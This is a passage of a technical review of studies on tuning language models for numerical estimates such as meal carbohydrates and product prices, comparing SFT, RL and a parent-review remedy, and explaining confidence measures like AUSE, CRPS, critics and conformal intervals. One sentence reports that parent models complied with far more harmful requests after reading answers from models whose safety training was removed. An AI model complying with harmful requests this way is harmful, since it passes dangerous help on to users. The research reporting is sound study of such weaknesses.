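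Dhaliwal and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the results only partly support it. The linear reward had the highest rate of the three RL versions at both sizes, but at 8 billion parameters the differences were only about 5 points, and the rate was still far below the untuned model's. The explanation also depends on how the program scored −1. If it treated −1 as an ordinary estimate, that reply would lose only 41 points for this meal, so the model could have declined without a large penalty. Training the same model with penalties of −50 and −500 would test the idea directly. A developer could also add unrelated requests to the training data and reward the model for declining to estimate.

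### Letting the original model answer last

Tang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no retraining. The untuned model, or parent, reads the SFT model's estimate before writing the final reply. Its instructions are to keep the numbers unless it finds an obvious error, such as a different food, a missing ingredient or a quantity that conflicts with the description.

The table shows averages across three small models and includes two controls in which a model reviews its own answer. The error is again macro MAE across three nutrients and energy.

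| Who answers | Error, English | Error, other languages | Replies in the user's language | Recognises non-food requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 35.3 | 85.6 | 77.3% | 98.8% |
| Parent, after its own answer | 36.6 | 77.4 | 83.4% | 99.7% |
| SFT model | 16.4 | 59.6 | 1.9% | 22.6% |
| SFT model, after its own answer | 17.3 | 64.4 | 1.3% | 17.9% |
| Parent, after the SFT model's answer | 18.4 | 63.6 | 73.7% | 98.0% |

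Combining the parent and SFT models kept 89% of SFT's improvement in English and 85% in other languages, and restored most of the abilities that SFT had removed. In the controls, a second attempt alone was not enough. The parent needed the SFT model's numbers, and the SFT model could not recover the lost abilities by rereading its own reply.

A simpler way to combine two models is to average their probabilities for each next token. In a smaller test with 100 descriptions in other languages, averaging produced replies in the right language only 11% to 36% of the time. After naming a food, the SFT models were nearly certain to write the English word "contributes". If one model gives a word a probability of 0.98 and the other gives it 0, the average is still 0.49, which is often high enough to make it the most likely choice. Once that word appears, the rest of the sentence tends to be in English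 too.

Tang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They treat the parent as a mixture of abilities, one of which already matches the ideal nutrition model, and assume that the SFT answer makes the parent rely on that ability. If the parent then gives that ability a probability of at least 1 − ε, the KL divergence from the ideal answers is at most −log(1 − ε), or about 0.11 when ε is 0.1. The proof is sound, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the parent already has the ability. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the parent copies the numbers, as instructed.

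Copying the first answer is a weakness when that answer is bad in a way the instructions don't mention. In a test using models whose safety training had been removed, the parents complied with 17% of harmful requests on average when working alone, but with 62% after reading the altered models' answers. In nutrition, a parent might similarly accept a plausible estimate for the wrong regional dish. The second reply also takes time. For English meals it averaged 823 tokens, compared with 415 for the SFT model's reply.

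It is less certain whether RL would make such a remedy unnecessary. Tang and colleagues compared eleven RL-trained mathematics models with the models they were trained from, and the average share of instructions followed barely changed, from 42.8% to 42.6%. In other models, SFT on programming reduced that share from 75.0% to 45.1%. But the models used as starting points for RL had already gone through SFT on long reasoning and had much lower scores to begin with, so their scores may have had less room to fall.

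### Why the untuned models scored so differently

Both nutrition studies used IFEval requests and the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, yet they report very different rates of invented estimates:

| Qwen-3, 8 billion parameters | Dhaliwal and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 41.8% | 0.4% |
| SFT | 33.2% | 89.3% |

The prompts probably explain most of the difference between the untuned models. Dhaliwal and colleagues' prompt gave only meals as examples and had no instruction for other requests. Tang and colleagues told the model to check first what kind of input it had received. If the input was unrelated to food, the model had to call it irrelevant, set every value to 0 and not invent a meal.

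Tang and colleagues also scored replies differently. They counted a reply as an invented estimate if it contained any of the English phrases they used to check the language of replies, rather than using a judge. This search would miss a meal that the untuned model invented in other words, so the model's true rate could be higher than 0.4%. Only running both prompts with the same judge would show how much higher.

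The clearer prompt did not protect the model from the effects of SFT. All 40,000 training prompts in Tang and colleagues' study contained the instruction about irrelevant input, but every input was a meal, so the instruction never affected the right answer. The model could ignore it without penalty, just as the Sokoban model ignored the names of the moves. The same applies to the instruction to reply in the user's language, because every meal in the training data was described in English. A developer who wants a tuned model to follow such instructions probably has to include training examples in which they change the right answer.

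## Confidence signals for numerical predictions and how they are scored

In classification, a confidence signal can be the probability that the answer is right. This doesn't work for numerical predictions, because they are almost always slightly wrong. For the bagel meal with 56.86 grams of carbohydrate, an estimate of 57 is excellent but not exactly right.

A tolerance lets us score a numerical estimate as right or wrong, for example by whether it is within 7.5 grams of the true value. But a miss of 8 grams then counts the same as a miss of 80, and the best tolerance depends on the user. An error of 7.5 grams usually changes an insulin dose by half a unit, but it changes the dose by one and a half units for someone who takes one unit per 5 grams. A more useful confidence signal gives the likely size of the error, a range that should contain the true value, or a probability for every possible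 value.

### Signals from a single answer

The signals that require the least computation use the probabilities the model gave its tokens as it wrote them. Dhaliwal and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens in the final number. This average ignores place value. If a model predicts a value in grams and writes 52.38 one character at a time, with a probability of 0.5 for the first digit and 1 for every other character, the average is 0.9. It would also be 0.9 if the last digit had the 0.5 probability instead, although the alternatives would then differ by hundredths of a gram rather than tens of grams.

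Step-by-step working can make the average even less informative. The model has usually written out the total before it gives its final answer, so it can copy the number with near certainty. Any uncertainty in the estimate, such as over the carbohydrate in a bagel, arose several lines earlier.

Entropy can cover the whole answer, including the working. At each step it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

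H = −Σ p × log p

Dhaliwal and colleagues compute the entropy H over the 20 most likely tokens, average it over the answer, and define confidence as 1 − (average H / maximum H). The maximum for 20 tokens is log 20, or about 3.0. A model that always split its probability evenly between two tokens would have an entropy of 0.69 and a confidence of 0.77. But uncertainty between "a cup of rice" and "one cup of rice" also lowers confidence, even though the choice doesn't change the number.

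A user can also ask the model how confident it is. Dhaliwal and colleagues requested the confidence either in the same reply as the estimate or in a separate step afterwards. Their prompts ask for a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how correct the estimate is, but do not define the scale in grams. The worked examples seem to follow an unstated rule. One gives a breakfast 75.25 grams with a confidence of 0.68, while the plain prompt gives the same breakfast 66.5 grams. The difference is 8.75 grams, and the bell-shaped reward for an error of that size is 0.68 of its maximum. The confidence prompts include neither the formula nor the 66.5, so the model could hardly work out what 0.68 means.

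Stated confidence also tends to be too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of a single answer separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of the four options in multiple-choice questions, with ratings that should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the totals averaged 135% to 243% when the user had proposed the answer and 198% to 315% when the model had. Presenting an estimate as the user's own might therefore reduce overconfidence, but both papers test answers that are either right or wrong, so it is uncertain whether their findings hold for numerical predictions.

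### Signals from repeated answers or extra training

When a model is asked the same question several times, the spread of its answers gives a confidence signal in the units of the task. Answers of 38, 40 and 41 grams suggest a smaller error than answers of 20, 45 and 90 grams. Park and colleagues use the standard deviation of the answers as their measure of uncertainty. This measure cannot detect an error that all the answers share, such as the bias towards typical portions.

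With extra training, a model can predict quantiles directly. A quantile is the value that a given share of outcomes fall below. If the 5% quantile of a price is 12 dollars and the 95% quantile is 30, then 12 to 30 dollars is a 90% interval. Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, replace the part of the model that picks the next token with a head that predicts 200 quantiles at once. They train each quantile q, at level τ, with a smoothed version of the pinball loss:

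- if the true value y is above q, loss = τ × (y − q)
- if y is below q, loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y)

For the 90% quantile and a true price of 50 dollars, predicting 40 gives a loss of 9 and predicting 60 gives a loss of 1. Because an underestimate gives nine times the loss of an equally large overestimate, the average loss is smallest when about 90% of the true prices fall below the prediction.

A probe is a small network that uses a model's hidden states to predict something about its answer, such as how much repeated answers would vary. An error predictor is trained on examples with known answers to estimate how far off the model is likely to be. PPO training produces one as a by-product, called the critic.

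| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens, or a second request |
| Spread across answers | Text only | One full answer per sample |
| Predicted quantiles | Weights and labelled training data | Very little |
| Probe | Hidden states, plus many sampled answers for training | Very little |
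| Error predictor | Labelled examples, usually hidden states or weights | One pass over the answer |

In tests by Dhaliwal and colleagues, the model took 3,108 milliseconds to write an answer and the critic took 74 milliseconds to assess it. Writing 32 answers one after another would therefore take about 100 seconds, although a server can write many of them in parallel.

### Ranking errors with AUSE

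A confidence signal ranks well if the predictions with the lowest confidence have the largest errors. It is well calibrated if its stated values are accurate. For example, its 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. A dietitian who can check only one meal in five needs good ranking to choose which meals to check. A person deciding whether a single estimate is safe to use for an insulin dose also needs good calibration.

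The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) measures ranking. It removes predictions one by one, starting with the least confident, and records the mean error of those that remain. It then compares this with a perfect ranking, which always removes the largest remaining error. Suppose five predictions have errors of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 28 grams:

| Number removed | Perfect ranking removes | Mean error left | Signal removes | Mean error left | Gap |
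|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10 | | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The AUSE is the average gap, 5.5 / 5 = 1.1 grams. Removing predictions at random would, on average, leave a mean error of 10 grams at every step and give an AUSE of 5.1 grams.

If every error doubles, every figure in the gap column doubles too, and the AUSE rises from 1.1 to 2.2, even though the signal ranks the predictions the same way. A higher AUSE on harder data therefore doesn't prove that the signal ranks worse. Dividing the AUSE by the MAE removes this effect, since 1.1 / 10 and 2.2 / 20 are both 0.11.

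Uniform overconfidence, by contrast, does not affect AUSE. Suppose the signal is a predicted error, and someone divides each one by ten. The order stays the same, so the AUSE is still 1.1 grams, although a user who relied on the predicted errors would now be far too confident.

The choice between AUSE and AUSE divided by MAE changes how the results of Dhaliwal and colleagues look. These are for the 4-billion-parameter model on English meals:

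| Signal | AUSE, untuned | AUSE, SFT | AUSE / MAE, untuned | AUSE / MAE, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, one step | 8.05 | 5.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Stated, two steps | 8.02 | 5.63 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 8.98 | 4.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Entropy | 8.81 | 4.23 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Judged by AUSE alone, all four signals improved with SFT. Judged by the ratio of AUSE to the model's error, the stated confidence got worse and the two token-based signals got somewhat better. On appliance prices, all four of this model's signals got worse by this ratio. The ratio is an imperfect correction because it also depends on how unequal the errors are. The published tables also give no AUSE for a random order, so it is unclear how far these signals beat chance. In the RL versions, the critic had a lower AUSE than any of the four signals.

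### Calibration and interval coverage

Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside a model's intervals. For 95% intervals it should be about 95%.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as what percentage of people from Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning led to wider intervals relative to the estimates, but not to significantly better coverage. As in carbohydrate estimation, the model has to supply facts from memory, but these questions contain much less text to interpret. Neither this study nor the others on confidence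 described here tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Asking for a higher level of confidence may not help either. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers as powers of ten. They compared the intervals that GPT-4o-mini stated with intervals built from its token probabilities:

| Intended coverage | Stated intervals | Intervals from token probabilities |
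|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

To build the second kind of interval, they took the most likely first tokens and added up the probabilities of the whole-number answers, starting with the most likely, until the total reached the intended level. The interval ran from the smallest of these answers to the largest. This is easy when the answer is a single short integer, but a price or a carbohydrate figure usually takes several tokens. Of their three commercial models, only GPT-4o-mini had an interface that exposed enough probabilities.

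Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons as if it could see only part of its own distribution. If that part holds a share β of the probability, an interval meant to cover a share c covers only β × c. With β = 0.65, the three intended levels would give 59%, 62% and 64%, which is close to the results for stated intervals. The theory would explain why coverage stays low however much confidence the user asks for, but not why the 90% intervals did better than the 95% ones.

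Conformal prediction can repair coverage with a set of examples whose true values are known. Epstein and colleagues measure how far each true value lies outside its interval, using a negative number if it lies inside. Suppose that nine meals give these results in grams:

−6, −4, −2, 0, 1, 3, 5, 8, 20

Only four of the nine intervals contain the true value. For 80% coverage, the method takes the eighth result, since 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8. That result is 8 grams, so the method extends every new interval by 8 grams at both ends, and an interval of 40 to 50 grams becomes 32 to 58. On average, the new intervals will contain at least 80% of true values if the new meals come from the same source as the nine. In both studies, conformal prediction brought coverage close to the intended level in most cases.

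The correction makes every interval in the example 16 grams wider, so the ranking by width and an AUSE based on it stay the same. Hobor and colleagues widen each interval in proportion to its original width, which also preserves the order within each set of questions.

Coverage can also improve simply because intervals become very wide. An interval from 0 to 1,000 grams contains the right answer for any normal meal and is useless. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, therefore adds the width to a penalty for missing:

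interval score = width + (2 / α) × distance outside the interval

Here α is the share of misses the interval allows, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval. A 90% interval of 30 to 50 grams scores 20 if the true value is inside it, and 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 if the true value is 55. Lower scores are better. At the 90% level, GPT-4o-mini's token-based intervals scored 33.3 and its stated ones 27.9, so the token-based intervals' better coverage did not make up for their extra width. Conformal prediction lowered the stated intervals' score to 20.8.

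### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to a full distribution instead of one interval. For K sampled answers p and a true value y, it is:

CRPS = average of |p − y| − half the average of |p − p′|

The first average measures how far the answers are from the true value. The second measures how far the answers are from each other, over all K² ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself. A lower CRPS is better, and 0 means every answer equals the true value. If all the answers are identical, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

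If the answers are 3, 4 and 8 and the true value is 5, their distances from 5 are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2. The distances between answers are 1, 5 and 4. Each counts twice among the nine ordered pairs, so their average is 20 / 9, and half of that is 1.11. The CRPS is 2 − 1.11 = 0.89.

Park and colleagues use this score to train a model. Their distribution-aware reward gives each answer credit for how much the CRPS would worsen without it:

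| Answer | Distance from 5 | CRPS of the other two | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

The answer 8 is the furthest from the true value but gets as much credit as the 4 and over three times as much as the 3. Without it, every answer would be too low. A reward based on squared error would give the 8 the lowest score, −9, and training would make all the answers more similar.

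The distribution-aware reward is highest when every answer is exactly right, so it does not favour variety for its own sake. With a small sample, it favours answers that are slightly too close together, because the average distance between answers includes each answer's zero distance to itself. With the 12 answers per input that Park and colleagues used in training, this makes the spread term about 8% too small.

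One study measured how often 90% intervals contained the true value (their coverage) across five datasets of program performance and molecular properties. The average gap between intended and actual coverage was 0.15 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.42 after reinforcement learning with a squared-error reward, and 0.03 with a distribution-aware reward. If the intervals were always too narrow, a gap of 0.42 means they contained the true value 48% of the time on average.

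These figures come after a recalibration step that rescaled the spread of each model's answers. The step matters because the raw answers were still much too similar. In predicting a program's peak memory, the model trained with the distribution-aware reward had an MAE of 29,100 bytes, but its answers had a standard deviation of only 303 bytes. With the squared-error reward, the standard deviation was 0.002 bytes, so the model in effect repeated one answer. A user who treated either model's raw spread as its likely error would be badly overconfident, and rescaling the spread requires labelled data.

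The distribution-aware reward gave the best CRPS on four of the five datasets. The exception was predicting how long GPU code takes to run, where SFT scored 0.307 and the reward scored 0.339. The reward's predictions were more accurate on this dataset, but its distributions were too narrow for a few hard cases. Without the worst 2% of cases, it scored slightly better than SFT.

### Quantiles for prices

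A model can be well calibrated and still give almost no information about a particular product. Vedula and colleagues tested this on Amazon products with three measures. Calibration error is the average gap between the share of prices that should fall below each quantile and the share that do. CRPS skill is 1 minus the ratio of the model's CRPS to that of a simple reference prediction, so 0 means no improvement over the reference. Width is the size of the 95% interval divided by the true price.

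| Method | Calibration error | CRPS skill | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, tuned with a quantile head | 0.042 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Prices of products with similar embeddings | 0.010 | 0.42 | 6.12 |
| Small network on embeddings | 0.045 | 0.03 | 16.76 |

Intervals based on the prices of similar products were the best calibrated, but for a 20-dollar item they would span about 122 dollars, compared with 18 for Mistral-7B. On used cars, the method with the lowest calibration error had a CRPS skill of only 0.01.

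Quantile training also improved the single best guess. The median of Mistral-7B's quantiles was off by 16.9% on average, compared with 20.8% for the same model trained to predict one price. All these results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because Vedula and colleagues had a language model remove about 100,000 Amazon listings with implausible prices, including some from the test data. People agreed with the model's decisions more than 94% of the time, but real listings contain such prices, and they are the hardest to cover.

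In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) add a special token to the input for each of 99 quantiles, so that each quantile can draw on different parts of the text. The input also includes eight similar items with their known distributions. On Airbnb listings, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the tokens cut the average width of the 95% intervals from 15.1% to 7.2% of the median price, with no change in CRPS skill.

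A narrower interval is not necessarily better, because its width doesn't include the model's uncertainty about the listing's general price level. The targets are the prices that one listing had in different months, so the intervals describe how much its price varies over time. In a comparison of training losses, the loss that Zhu and colleagues prefer gave intervals only 3.6% wide, although the predicted quantiles were off by 27% on average. For a listing at 200 dollars a night, that means an interval about 7 dollars wide and a typical error of more than 50 dollars.

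Pinball losses gave intervals about 151% wide and a higher CRPS skill, 0.53 against 0.47, but the predictions themselves were less accurate, with an average error of 33%. Zhu and colleagues call such wide intervals impractical, though the intervals probably give users a more realistic idea of how wrong a prediction might be.

### Reading the spread from hidden states

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs without Autoregression*, asked whether a model's hidden states contain the spread of its answers before it generates any digits. They gave Llama-2-7B, an older open model, series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 answers for each. They then trained a probe to predict seven quantiles of those answers from the hidden states at the end of the input. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude and another predicts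 the value on that scale, so that the largest numbers don't dominate training.

On new series of the same kind, the probe's 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1% of the model's sampled answers. A similar probe for the average answer needed only a single pass through the model to predict the true next value about as well as averaging 20 to 25 samples. This saves computation only after the model has generated about 6.6 million samples, 100 for each of about 66,000 series, and each new model needs its own probe.

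This coverage measures how often the intervals contain the model's own answers, not the true values. If a model always answers about 40 grams for a meal that contains 90, a perfect probe will give a narrow interval around 40. The probe estimates the spread of repeated answers with less computation, so its intervals will reflect any overconfidence in that spread. A user would still need examples with known answers to correct this. Piskorz and colleagues also worked only with series of numbers, so it remains to be shown that a probe can do the same for a described meal or product.

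## Whether confidence signals hold up on shifted data

A confidence signal trained on examples learns where a model goes wrong on those examples. If the examples are American meals, the largest errors might come from takeaway food, so the signal learns to give such descriptions low confidence. When the model is then used on Ethiopian meals, its largest errors might come from injera, a flatbread that the signal has not learned to give low confidence. The predictions would get worse without any drop in confidence.

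Early tests supported this worry. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2022) compared eight models on labelling tasks in English, Danish and Finnish. It used Kendall's τ to measure how well the order of a model's uncertainties matched the order of its losses. In Danish, the models were trained to find names in news and then tested on tweets. τ fell from 0.56 to 0.25 for a fine-tuned version of BERT, an early pretrained network, but only from 0.50 to 0.47 for a simpler network trained from scratch. More training data also tended to make the pretrained models' uncertainty less informative on unfamiliar text. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning erases features that would have raised the uncertainty.

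The contrast comes mostly from Danish, where the shifted test set had only 109 texts. In Finnish, τ fell by about a third for both models, from 0.39 to 0.26 for the same kind of BERT model and from 0.29 to 0.19 for the simpler network, and remained higher for BERT. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are small and old and the tasks have no numerical answers.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related pattern persists in newer models. On image classification and multiple-choice questions, calibration was best early in fine-tuning and then got substantially worse, while accuracy barely improved. If the pattern also holds for numerical prediction, choosing the version of a model with the lowest error, as Dhaliwal and colleagues did for SFT, may favor one whose probabilities have become less informative.

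### Predicting the loss

Researchers can train a second model to predict the first one's error instead of reading confidence from the first model's probabilities. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) call this loss prediction and examine when it beats the first model's own estimate. Their theory covers yes-or-no questions. If a model gives "yes" a probability p, its estimate of its expected squared loss is p × (1 − p).

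Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for every question in some group, but the right answer is "yes" only half the time. The model's answers imply an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but the actual average is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34. A loss predictor that can recognise the group can learn to predict 0.34. The same information could also be used to change the model's answer to 0.5, which would lower the loss to 0.25.

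Gollakota and colleagues prove that, in general, a loss predictor can beat the model's own estimate of its loss only if the model is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the predictor can identify. A model without such groups is called multicalibrated. Whether the predictor can find such a group depends on whether it has access to the model's answer alone, the input as well, or also an internal representation of the input. It can have an advantage if it has information the model lacks, such as a doctor's notes that were missing from the model's training data.

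Loss prediction also affects how well a classifier can choose which questions to leave unanswered. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that the gap between a model's ranking of its answers and a perfect ranking depends closely on how well the model can predict its own mistakes. AUSE measures the same kind of gap for numerical errors.

The result does not fully apply to a model that returns one number. Suppose "a plate of pasta" means 30 grams of carbohydrate half the time and 90 grams the other half. An answer of 60 is always wrong by 30 grams, and a second model can learn to predict that error, but no single answer has a lower expected absolute error. Here, the second model can predict the loss well because the text is vague, not because the first model has made a correctable mistake.

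Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, separate these two sources of error:

expected squared error = variance of the true values + (prediction − their average)²

Suppose the true values for a description average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 20, and a model answers 50. The expected squared error is 500, of which 400 comes from the spread of the true values and 100 from the model's answer being 10 grams below their average. More knowledge could remove only the 100. The total matters for deciding whether to trust the estimate, but the removable part is more useful for deciding which meals to add to the training data.

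The spread of repeated answers does not reflect any error that the answers share. Lahlou and colleagues raise the same objection to measuring disagreement between several networks, so they train an error predictor directly on observed errors.

An error predictor should learn from the main model's errors on examples that the main model did not train on. Errors on its training examples are usually smaller, so a predictor trained on them will tend to underestimate the error on new inputs. Lahlou and colleagues also give the error predictor extra information, such as how common similar inputs were in the training data and how much several models disagree. When the main model was repeatedly retrained on new data, the input alone was not enough for reliable estimates. Their tests included tasks with images and drug combinations, but none with text descriptions.

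### How a critic learns to predict error

The critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO) becomes a loss predictor when the reward depends only on the error. In training, its own loss for each answer is:

critic loss = (predicted reward − actual reward)²

This loss is smallest when the critic predicts the average reward for answers of that kind.

Dhaliwal and colleagues used two rewards that fall steadily with the error:

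- linear reward = −|error|
- bell-shaped reward = 8 × exp(−error² / (2 × 10²))

The 10 in the second formula is the tolerance, in grams or dollars. For an error of 10 grams, the linear reward is −10 and the bell-shaped reward is 8 × exp(−0.5) = 4.85. Dividing the critic's prediction by the maximum reward of 8 gives a confidence between 0 and 1, so a prediction of 4.85 gives a confidence of 0.61. The third reward they tested was pass/fail, and its critic predicts the probability that an estimate is within 7.5 grams or 5 dollars.

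The linear critic's output is easier to interpret. If it predicts −12, the average error for such answers should be 12 grams. The bell-shaped critic's output can't be converted directly to an average error. If an estimate is exactly right half the time and 30 grams off the other half, the average error is 15 grams, but the average reward is the same as for a constant error of 11.7 grams. The bell-shaped reward also barely distinguishes an error of 40 grams from one of 100, since the reward is close to 0 for both.

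For new meals, the critic may predict errors that are too small, even if it ranks them correctly. Training went through the same meals five times, so after the first pass the critic was learning from errors on meals that the model had already been trained on. Lahlou and colleagues warn about a similar problem.

### Ranking errors before and after a shift

These are the AUSE results for meals, where a lower value means a ranking closer to perfect. The brackets give AUSE divided by MAE:

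| Signal | 4 billion parameters, English | Five languages | 8 billion parameters, English | Five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, confidence stated in two steps | 5.63 (0.55) | 13.27 (0.44) | 5.57 (0.57) | 15.71 (0.62) |
| SFT, token probability | 4.49 (0.44) | 20.45 (0.68) | 4.65 (0.48) | 12.51 (0.49) |
| SFT, entropy | 4.23 (0.41) | 20.62 (0.69) | 4.42 (0.45) | 12.23 (0.48) |
| Critic, pass/fail reward | 3.70 (0.25) | 5.90 (0.22) | 2.93 (0.23) | 5.96 (0.25) |
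| Critic, linear reward | 2.94 (0.26) | 7.14 (0.30) | 2.59 (0.22) | 4.92 (0.23) |
| Critic, bell-shaped reward | 3.18 (0.27) | 6.17 (0.25) | 2.58 (0.25) | 5.76 (0.23) |

And for prices:

| Signal | 4 billion parameters, appliances | Electronics | 8 billion parameters, appliances | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, confidence stated in two steps | 10.46 (0.84) | 13.61 (0.77) | 10.08 (0.85) | 13.38 (0.79) |
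| SFT, token probability | 7.70 (0.62) | 13.98 (0.79) | 7.49 (0.63) | 13.17 (0.78) |
| SFT, entropy | 7.39 (0.59) | 13.56 (0.76) | 7.05 (0.60) | 13.05 (0.77) |
| Critic, pass/fail reward | 2.86 (0.19) | 3.62 (0.19) | 2.94 (0.20) | 4.86 (0.28) |
| Critic, linear reward | 2.76 (0.22) | 3.61 (0.18) | 2.86 (0.23) | 3.49 (0.21) |
| Critic, bell-shaped reward | 2.68 (0.19) | 4.31 (0.22) | 2.52 (0.19) | 3.66 (0.23) |

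Every AUSE rose after the shift, but so did the errors. The linear critic's AUSE on meals more than doubled at 4 billion parameters, while its ratio rose only from 0.26 to 0.30. Across the twelve comparisons, the critics' ratios changed by −0.04 to +0.08, so the critics ranked errors about as well on shifted data as on familiar data.

The signals from the SFT models were less consistent. At 4 billion parameters, the ratio for token probability rose from 0.44 to 0.68 on meals, while at 8 billion the ratio for entropy barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.48. The smaller model's stated confidence improved on shifted meals. These results therefore don't show that SFT generally ruins confidence signals on unfamiliar data.

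Removing predictions in random order provides a baseline for these ratios. It leaves the mean error unchanged on average, and it gives a ratio of about 0.65 if the errors follow an exponential distribution, with many small errors and a few large ones. Against this baseline, token probability in the smaller SFT model was no better than chance on shifted meals. The baseline is rough because it is lower when errors are more equal and higher when a few are extremely large.

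It can never exceed 1, however, because a perfect ranking can't leave an error below zero. On electronics, 6 of the 20 results for stated confidence were above 1. The highest was 1.18, for the untuned 8-billion-parameter model when it gave its price and confidence in one reply. A shop choosing which prices to check would have done better, averaged over all cut-offs, to pick at random than to use these confidence scores.

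At 4 billion parameters, the critic trained on the pass/fail reward ranked predictions best on shifted meals, although that reward doesn't reflect how large a miss is. Its model was less accurate than the one trained on the linear reward, with an MAE of 27.24 grams against 23.69. If the errors are exponentially distributed, removing the least confident predictions leaves both models with a mean error of about 15.6 grams, averaged over all cut-offs, so the better ranking would not give a user more accurate predictions.

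Small differences between critics may not mean much. When Dhaliwal and colleagues varied the tolerance from 8 to 12 grams, the ratio on English meals ranged from 0.23 to 0.27. The critics' advantage over the other signals is usually far larger than that range. It was smallest for the 4-billion-parameter linear model on shifted meals, where entropy had a ratio of 0.36 and the critic 0.30. On electronics, the same two signals had ratios of 0.76 and 0.18.

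### Objections to the comparison

The critic was trained on true errors, whereas token probability, entropy and stated confidence all come from a model that never receives feedback on its confidence. A fairer comparison would be with an error predictor trained on the SFT model's mistakes, using meals held out from that model's training. If this predictor ranked errors as well as the critic, the critic's advantage might come from its training data rather than from reinforcement learning. Users with English descriptions would then have no reason to prefer PPO, because the SFT models had the lowest error on English meals.

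Dhaliwal and colleagues also did not test the spread of repeated answers or a probe on the model's hidden states. The spread can be measured without labelled data, so its quality under shift can't depend on where the labels came from. But generating repeated answers would take far more computation than the critic.

An even simpler confidence signal is the predicted number itself. Large meals and expensive products tend to have large errors, so treating smaller predictions as more reliable might work well without extra computation. This rule would also work for both appliances and electronics. If the critic has mostly learned to assign low confidence to high prices, that would explain why it held up so well on electronics, but a user could do the same without a second network. Reporting the AUSE for this rule would show whether the critic does better.

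AUSE is unaffected by uniform overconfidence, so these results also do not show whether the critic's predicted values are accurate. A simple check would be to compare the critic's average prediction with the average reward on shifted data, but Dhaliwal and colleagues do not do this.

They also don't report the critic's output for requests unrelated to food. If the critic gave the Zelda limerick a low score, an app could withhold the carbohydrate estimate. But the critic was never trained on such requests, so its score could just as easily be high.

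The method also requires access to the model's training. For a closed commercial model, the nearest alternative is an error predictor that uses only the text. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) presents one that predicts a model's confidence from the question and the model's answer. A similar predictor for numerical errors could work with the strongest models of late 2026, but Dhaliwal and colleagues tested only models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

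### Prediction intervals after a shift

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors on labelled examples. It guarantees average coverage only for data from the same source as those examples. It worked well on such data in the tests by Epstein and colleagues.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose we have the errors from nine old meals and add a new meal from the same source. The new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. The eighth-smallest of the nine old errors can therefore serve as the limit for an 80% interval. This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new ones would not change any probabilities. After a shift, the new errors may tend to rank highest.

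The loss of coverage can be large. The 4-billion-parameter SFT model's average error was 10.23 grams in English and 30.02 grams in the five other languages. If the errors followed an exponential distribution in both cases, an interval of 23.6 grams either side of the estimate would contain 90% of the true values in English but only 54% in the other languages.

Conformal prediction allows errors to follow a distribution of any shape, but it assumes that the old and new data are exchangeable. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), which builds intervals around ratings by language models, describes the method as free of assumptions about the data distribution, which can obscure this condition. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists non-exchangeable data among the main obstacles to using the method with language models.

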